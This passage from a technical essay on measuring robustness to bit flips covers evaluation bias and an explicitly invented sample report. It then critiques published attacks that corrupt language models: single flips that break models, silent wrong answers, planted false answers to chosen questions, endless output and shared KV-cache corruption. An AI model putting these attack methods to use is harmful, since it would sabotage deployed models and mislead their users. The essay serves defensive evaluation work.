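| 9,000 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 10.7 points | 14.2 points |

This bias is separate from the overfitting of flips to the attack examples, and it occurs even if the search used none of the evaluation examples. It affects the results of Stutz and colleagues because they scored all 80 restarts on the same 9,000 images and reported the highest error.

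The bias probably has little effect on their conclusions. For AdvBET's robust error of 26.22% at 320 flips, the average bias is at most about 1.1 points. Restarts tend to break many of the same images, so their errors are correlated and chance inflates the maximum less. AdvBET's highest error also came from attacks on the last layer, while attacks on the first layer reached only 12.33%, too low for a chance variation of one point to make them the maximum. RandBET's error at this budget was 7.64 points higher than AdvBET's, and the bias affects both networks in the same direction.

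Running fewer restarts would be a bad way to avoid the bias, because it would reduce the bias by at most a point and might miss much more damage.

A better remedy is to choose the restart on one set of images and score it on another:

1. Search for flips on the attack examples.
2. Measure the error of every restart on a set of selection examples.
3. Choose the restart with the highest error there.
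4. Score only that restart on the evaluation examples, and report the result.

Chance may still influence which restart is selected in the third step, but it doesn't inflate the error measured on new images. The evaluator may sometimes choose a slightly weaker restart. If two restarts have true errors of 26% and 25%, 1,000 selection examples will favour the weaker one up to about 30% of the time. Choosing it lowers the expected reported error by one point, but the reported error is still, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the true worst case.

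An evaluator who has already scored every restart on all 9,000 images can correct the result without running another attack. They choose the worst restart on one half of the images and score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This requires only a record of which images the model misclassified under each restart, about 90 kilobytes for 80 restarts.

The per-example worst case for altered inputs doesn't have this problem if the network always gives the same output for the same input. An altered image within the budget that the network misclassifies is a real failure, however many restarts it took to find.

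A randomized defence may misclassify an image on one attempt and classify it correctly on the next, so many restarts can produce errors even if the attack does nothing. If the attacker may submit each image only once, the evaluator should choose one altered version of each image and test it again with new random draws.

### A model report

Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to report all of an attack's settings and explain how they chose them. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. The following report does this for an imaginary ten-class image classifier, and all of its numbers are invented.

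| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Network | 5 million weights of 8 bits; separate range for each layer, unsigned integers, rounding to the nearest step; group normalization |
| Example sets | 100 attack examples, 1,900 selection examples and 8,000 evaluation examples, all from the test data and fixed before any attack |
| Clean error | 5.2% (±0.5) |
| Random bit errors | p = 1% in all stored parameters; 300 new error patterns |
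| Result for random bit errors | Mean 7.5%, standard deviation 0.3 points, worst pattern 8.4% |
| Threat model for bit flips | The attacker wants any wrong label, knows the weights, gradients and memory layout, and can flip any stored weight bit but at most one per weight |
| Attack budget for bit flips | 320 flips, fixed in advance; also tested at 160 and 640 |
| Attacks with bit flips | Gradient attack, untargeted and with each of ten targets, on all layers, the first layer or the last layer; untargeted BFA with one flip per iteration |
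| Restarts at 320 flips | Gradient attack: 10 for each of 33 settings, then 70 more with the two best settings. BFA: 50 |
| Effort at 320 flips | 100 iterations per gradient restart and 320 per BFA restart; about nine hours on one graphics processor |
| Check on the number of restarts | Average highest error on the selection examples: 28.6% with 100 gradient restarts, 28.8% with 200 and 28.9% with 400 |
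| Worst restart at 320 flips | 28.1% (±1.0) on the evaluation examples; targeted at "ship", last layer; 23 gradient restarts came within one point of the highest selection error |
| Worst restart at other budgets | 14.9% at 160 flips and 80.2% at 640 |
| Threat model for altered inputs | White-box attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 |
| Result for altered inputs | AutoAttack on the first 1,000 evaluation examples; per-example worst case 100% |
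| Released files | Code, trained weights, positions of the flipped bits, and a list of right and wrong answers for every restart |

The chosen restart had an error of 28.9% on the selection examples and 28.1% on the evaluation examples. A small drop is normal when an evaluator picks the highest of many results, so the report uses the lower figure. The attack on altered inputs needed no further restarts because it had already succeeded on every image.

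These figures justify the following claim:

"We ran 400 restarts of a gradient attack and 50 of BFA, each limited to 320 chosen bit flips and at most one per weight. The highest robust error we found was 28.1% (±1.0). The mean robust error was 7.5% with random flips in 1% of the stored bits. We are 95% confident that at least 99% of chips that match our simulation have an error of 8.4% or less on our evaluation examples. The network is not robust to altered inputs with a per-pixel budget of 8/255."

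A better search might find 320 flips that raise the error above 28.1%, so 28.1% may not be the maximum. The evaluator can make a stronger claim about random errors, because they drew the 300 patterns at random and can calculate how likely such a sample is to miss the worst 1% of chips.

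## Testing large language models for bit flips

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to its input before calculating the next, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Evaluators also have to decide which changes count as damage. An answer from a model with flipped bits may be fluent but false, unreadable, many times too long or merely worded differently, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong.

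Many language models also store their weights as floating-point numbers, in which one bit flip can do far more harm than in the 8-bit integers used by the image classifiers.

### Flips that produce invalid numbers

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent and a fraction. Its value is normally

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias).

Float32 has an 8-bit exponent with a bias of 127. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has the same exponent size and bias but a shorter fraction. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has a 5-bit exponent with a bias of 15.

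A weight of 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^−1, and float32 stores its exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives 254, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^127, or about 2.6 × 10^38. For a weight of 1.5, the stored exponent is 127, or 01111111, and the same flip gives eight ones. Float32 reserves that pattern for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), which marks an invalid result, and here the weight becomes NaN.

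| Weight | After the flip in float32 or bfloat16 | After the flip in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 6.8 × 10^36 | about 1,311 |
| 0.75 | about 2.6 × 10^38 | 49,152 |
| 1.5 | NaN | NaN |
| 5 | about 1.5 × 10^−38 | about 0.00008 |

Most weights in a language model are well below 1 in magnitude, so flipping the top exponent bit usually makes them enormous. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) measured the effect of each bit position by flipping bits in float16 calculations while a model read its prompt. The paper reports that a Phi model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 62.79% after flips in the top exponent bit and between 80.46% and 92.89% after flips in other bits. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered yes would score roughly the same as the Phi model did after top exponent flips. The paper flipped bits in calculations rather than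 stored weights, but the top exponent bit has the same effect on any float16 number.

A test that leaves out the exponent will miss most of this damage. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) describes an experiment that flipped single bits in GPT-2, an early language model, but only fraction bits. Over 30 random seeds, flips in just one of ten layers significantly worsened the model's predictions. This result doesn't show that GPT-2 tolerates bit flips in general, because the experiment didn't test the exponent.

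NaN spreads quickly because any sum that includes it is also NaN, so the evaluation protocol has to state how to score a model that produces no valid output. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 error patterns on four-option questions. The model's accuracy is 70% with 93 of them, and it produces only NaN with the other seven. If the evaluator drops the failed runs, the mean accuracy is 70%. If they count every answer in those runs as wrong, it is 65.1%. They can also get 66.9% by accident, because some software picks the first option when all the scores are NaN, and that option is right about a quarter of the time. The failed runs then have the same accuracy as random guessing.

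Comparisons between attacks also depend on this choice. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, ran the older bit flip attack, BFA, on a float32 model with 1.8 billion weights. The run ended after four flips because they had caused a numerical error. The paper's table lists the result as 73% accuracy, which makes the attack look weak. A model that can no longer calculate is useless to its owner, so an evaluator who counts any failure as damage should record this attack as a success.

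The safest rule is to count invalid outputs as errors and also report their share separately, because an operator will notice a crash and can reload the weights, but may not notice wrong answers. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists results for each bit position, which keeps such failures visible. In training runs of a small language model with faults in one of 32 positions, six exponent positions led to NaN, four more raised the loss beyond its normal variation, and the rest had no noticeable effect, so a single average over all 32 would have been NaN.

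### Random flips in billions of weights

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. At a bit error rate of one in a billion, about 112 of them flip, including about 7 top exponent bits. The chance that no top exponent bit flips is 0.09%. At a rate of 1.4 in a trillion, one copy of the model in a hundred still has at least one such flip. The earlier tests on image classifiers used a rate of 1%, ten million times one in a billion.

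Some of these flips are harmless, such as one in a weight that the model uses only for a rare word. But evaluators can't expect a meaningful test if they reuse a bit error rate from a small integer network on a large floating-point one. They should choose a rate for the hardware in question and state how many flips of the top exponent bit it implies.

Storing weights as integers reduces the danger but does not remove it. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, at a bit error rate of 0.03% in its 8-bit weights, which flips roughly 200,000 bits. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Most of the 500 error patterns left perplexity near normal, but 26 pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. In the collapsed copies they examined, they found flips that could each reproduce the collapse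 alone.

A test with 50 patterns, a common number for image classifiers, would have a 7% chance of missing this kind of failure. Liu and Chen report the share of patterns above a stated limit instead of the mean; the worst pattern alone would raise the mean by about 13 points. With their proposed defence, they saw no failures in 1,000 trials, which puts the failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence for each model and error rate tested.

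They also specify that bits may flip only in the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers, which hold most of its weights. Their results therefore don't cover the scale factors that convert integers back into weights, although one damaged scale factor can change a whole group of weights.

Liu and Chen's test against an attacker who fully knows the defence is less convincing. They found that the attacker would have to change thousands of bits to reproduce particular one-bit failures from the undefended model. But an attacker has no reason to reproduce an old failure if a new one takes fewer flips. They also ran a fresh gradient search on the defended weights with up to 100 flips, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

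### Three evaluations of chosen flips

Researchers have flipped chosen bits in language models to test attacks with very different goals. SBFA aims to ruin a model with a single flip. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce wrong answers in readable text. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) aims to plant chosen false answers to two questions without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

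The benchmarks include MMLU (four-option questions in 57 subjects), SST-2 (classifying sentences as positive or negative), DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| | SBFA | SilentStriker | TFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in main test | Seven, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights | Five, with 3 to 32 billion | Three, with 8 to 14 billion |
| Number formats | Bfloat16 and 8-bit integers | 8-bit integers and 4-bit floating point | Bfloat16 and 8-bit integers |
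| Flips | Usually one; search stops below guessing level or after 500 rounds | 50 in 8-bit models, 100 in 4-bit models | At most 50; 3 to 14 used |
| Examples for the search | 200 for gradients, 100 for choosing the flip | Two simple questions | Two target questions, four similar ones and a general benchmark |
| Examples for scoring | 100, apparently the same ones that chose the flip | DROP, GSM8K, TriviaQA and Wikipedia text | The two target questions; DROP, GSM8K and TriviaQA for side effects |
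| Success measure | Accuracy below guessing | Low accuracy with readable output | The chosen false answers appear |
| Repetitions | Best of three random seeds | Single values in the main results | None reported |

#### SBFA

A single bit flip reduced accuracy to 0% in all 14 bfloat16 tests, from 53–77% on MMLU and 83–96% on SST-2. When only the 8-bit integer weights could flip, one flip reduced accuracy to below random guessing in 11 of 14 tests.

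Guo and colleagues report the clean accuracy, the threshold for success and the number of examples, but they give only the best of three runs. They also seem to have picked each flip by its effect on the same 100 examples they used to measure accuracy. This overlap exaggerates an attack's strength, but not enough to explain zero correct answers out of 100. If the true accuracy were above about 8%, an evaluator would be unlikely to see that result, even after choosing among 300 candidate flips, 100 in each run.

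Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment that used MMLU to find the bit flips and other benchmarks to test their effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 0% on GSM8K and from 95% to 0% on SST-2. The search did not use questions from these benchmarks, so the flips had damaged the model in general.

The paper also counts how many single flips can break each model, for instance 15 for Qwen3-4B and 40 for Qwen3-14B on MMLU, and treats the count as a sign of vulnerability. But the search tests only its 100 most promising candidates, so the count can't exceed 100 and depends partly on how well the search ranks candidates.

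#### SilentStriker

Xu and colleagues flipped 50 bits in the 8-bit version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K and from 74.8% to 12.6% on TriviaQA. They chose which bits to flip using two questions written by another language model and measured accuracy on established benchmarks, so overfitting to the search questions can't inflate these results. They also report every model's accuracy without flips and show how the damage varies with the number of flips. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy had dropped sharply by 20 flips in the 8-bit version and by 40 in the 4-bit version.

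They also tested how many search questions the attack needs, averaging over three different sets of questions, and found little change beyond two questions. The main results have no such averages and no measure of spread, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary if the search were repeated.

As with the image classifiers, the result depended heavily on how the bits were chosen. In 4-bit weights, flipping 500 bits chosen by a simple rule had no noticeable effect, while a better rule needed only 40 flips to have one.

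#### TFL

The attack produced both chosen false answers on all three models within its limit of 50 flips. The number of flips depended heavily on the answer. It took one flip to make Qwen3-8B say that the first president of the United States was William Henry Harrison, who was the ninth, and eight to make it give an unrelated Japanese name. Producing unrelated false answers to both questions took 32 flips, compared with four for plausible ones. Two questions and a handful of answers are too few to establish how many flips a targeted attack needs in general.

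Guo and colleagues claim their attack does little damage to a model's answers to unrelated questions, but their main results omit the models' accuracy before the attack. After the attack, the 8-bit Llama model scored 36% on TriviaQA and Qwen3-8B scored 48%. Xu and colleagues measured 74.8% and 70.9% for the same models without bit flips, so the attack may have eliminated between a third and half of their correct answers. However, the two papers probably used different test conditions, since Qwen3-8B scored higher on DROP after Guo and colleagues' attack than the undamaged model did in Xu and colleagues' paper. Measuring the damage reliably would require results from before and after the attack under the same test conditions.

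The researchers don't report whether a reworded question still gets the false answer, or how the model answers the four similar questions after the attack. They also label one Qwen3-8B result as 8-bit in one table and as bfloat16 in others. In copying SilentStriker's results, they swap the two number formats for two of the three models and list 50 flips instead of 100 for the 4-bit models.

#### Comparing results between papers

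The SBFA paper reports a clean accuracy of 23% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, while the SilentStriker paper reports 65.7%. The papers use different number formats, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. The prompt, the permitted answer length and the rule for extracting the final answer can all change a benchmark score. Evaluators should therefore test the undamaged model and every attack under the same conditions instead of copying results from other papers.

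### Choosing a measure for generated text

Benchmark accuracy is the closest equivalent to a classifier's robust accuracy, but its meaning depends on how the software reads the model's answers. Random guessing on MMLU gets about 25% right, so SBFA's 0% means that the damaged model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The same kind of damage left Qwen3-8B with 41% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, probably because the software for that benchmark compares the model's scores for the listed options instead of asking it to write an answer.

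Free-form answers are harder to mark. When Xu and colleagues asked a damaged model for the tallest mountain in the world, it answered Mauna Kea in Hawaii instead of Mount Everest. They present this as a fluent wrong answer, although Mauna Kea is taller when measured from its base on the sea floor.

Perplexity needs no answer key. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N,

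perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N ).

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Measuring perplexity is a good way to detect gibberish, but it can miss an attack that makes a model's answers wrong. GenBFA reduced the 8-bit Llama model's accuracy to 0% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.5 to about 550,000. SilentStriker raised it only to 60.4, although the model lost most of its correct answers on GSM8K. A test that flags perplexity above 1,000 would catch GenBFA but miss SilentStriker.

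Xu and colleagues also had a language model rate how natural the output looked, from 0 to 100. On GSM8K, the score fell from 66.0 to 63.0 (or 61.1, according to their introduction), which they count as a slight drop. But they instructed the judge to be very lenient and to give 60 to 80 points even to meaningless text if it contained recognizable words. The undamaged model's 66.0 is in that range, so the score hardly distinguishes good writing from bad. Human readers, or a stricter judge that doesn't know which model wrote the text, would provide better evidence.

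Neither accuracy nor perplexity reveals every kind of damage. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied flips that stop a model from ending its answers, which costs money if the customer pays by the token. They tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. These are two of their results on SST-2:

| | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 18 flips | Mixtral, 111 flips |
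|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.9% → 2.0% | 80.9% → 92.0% |
| Perplexity | 1.69 → 1.81 | 1.47 → 1.68 |
| Average increase in output length | 87,300% | 4,990% |

Both models would seem almost intact to an evaluator who measured only perplexity, and Mixtral would seem improved to one who measured only accuracy, even though its answers had become about 50 times as long. The perplexities are so close to 1 that the researchers probably measured them on the models' own output, where repetition makes the next word easy to predict. Measuring perplexity on a fixed text avoids this problem.

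Targeted attacks need another measure because they can barely change average accuracy. If both of TFL's target questions were in a benchmark of 1,000 questions, two wrong answers would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator who claims that a model resists such attacks should name the questions the model must keep answering correctly and test them in several wordings. To measure side effects, they should compare the damaged model with the clean one on closely related questions as well as on general benchmarks.

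### Flips in the KV cache

Bit flips can also damage data outside the weights. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. If many users' requests begin with the same instructions, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, keeps one copy of the results for those instructions and uses it for all the requests.

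Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated single flips in this shared copy. In each trial they recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to a group of requests, flipped one bit of a bfloat16 value, and ran the same requests again. The model always chose its most probable next token, because random choices would have changed the answers anyway. In 60 control trials without flips, every answer matched the first one exactly, so the flips must have caused any differences in the main test. Its 2,400 trials were spread evenly over the 16 bit positions and ended as follows:

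| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No answer changed | 325 | 13.5% |
| Some answers changed | 1,797 | 74.9% |
| All answers changed but remained readable | 102 | 4.3% |
| Answers collapsed into incoherent or repetitive text | 176 | 7.3% |

The top exponent bit caused 127 of the 176 collapses. Flips in the sign or the fraction caused none.

Bit flips can change a model's answer without making it wrong. In one published example, the model suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as the name of an atom to display, and either would do. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how far the new text differed from the old, not whether it was correct, so their results don't give a robust error. An evaluator could measure robust error by testing the model on questions with known answers, with the same damage to its cache.

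Tests on weights, such as comparison with a clean copy, would miss this damage because the weights stay intact. The effects also spread differently from those of damaged weights. In a separate experiment, requests that began with other instructions gave exactly the same answers as before in all 120 trials. For requests that used the damaged cache copy, the harm continued as long as the copy remained in memory, with no decline over 100 successive requests. Anyone who claims that a language model withstands bit flips should therefore state whether the claim covers the cache.

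### Simulated flips and real memory

The main results of SBFA, SilentStriker and the Groundhog attack come from simulations in which the researchers changed bits in software and measured the result. Simulation is the right way to test a claim of robustness when any bit may flip, but it doesn't show that an attacker could make those changes in a particular computer. Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated a physical flip in a chosen part of the shared cache. When they reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers and offered a fix, the maintainers declined the fix because they considered the attack implausible in current systems.

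The TFL study gives evidence that one computer's memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer, but not that the complete attack works on a running language model. Guo and colleagues profiled the memory of an older desktop computer and found 5,490,033 bits that Rowhammer could flip, about half from 0 to 1 and the rest from 1 to 0. If they profiled both of its 4-gigabyte modules completely, that is about one bit in 12,500. They describe carrying out their chosen flips on this machine, but they give no separate results for the physical flips, such as how many attempts succeeded or how the model then performed. The memory was also too small for the models, since a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16 and the two modules together hold 8 gigabytes.

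Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, reporting that they physically flipped one chosen bit in a language model in as little as 31.7 seconds, with a 100% success rate, and that accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0%. They also compared 15 chosen bits with 15 random ones in software, as a useful control. But some of their results are hard to interpret. For flips in the parts of the model file that describe its contents, they list an accuracy of 0 and a perplexity of exactly 100, which looks more like a placeholder for a file that wouldn't load than a measurement. Until another group repeats the physical attack, it is much weaker evidence than the simulated results, which anyone with the weights can check.

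A physical demonstration of bit flips applies to the hardware it was run on. To make it useful to others, researchers should name the memory and its protections, report the number of failed attempts and any unintended flips, and measure the model's accuracy while the physical flips are in place. A failed attempt on one machine is weak evidence about others, since even memory modules of the same type can differ in which bits flip.
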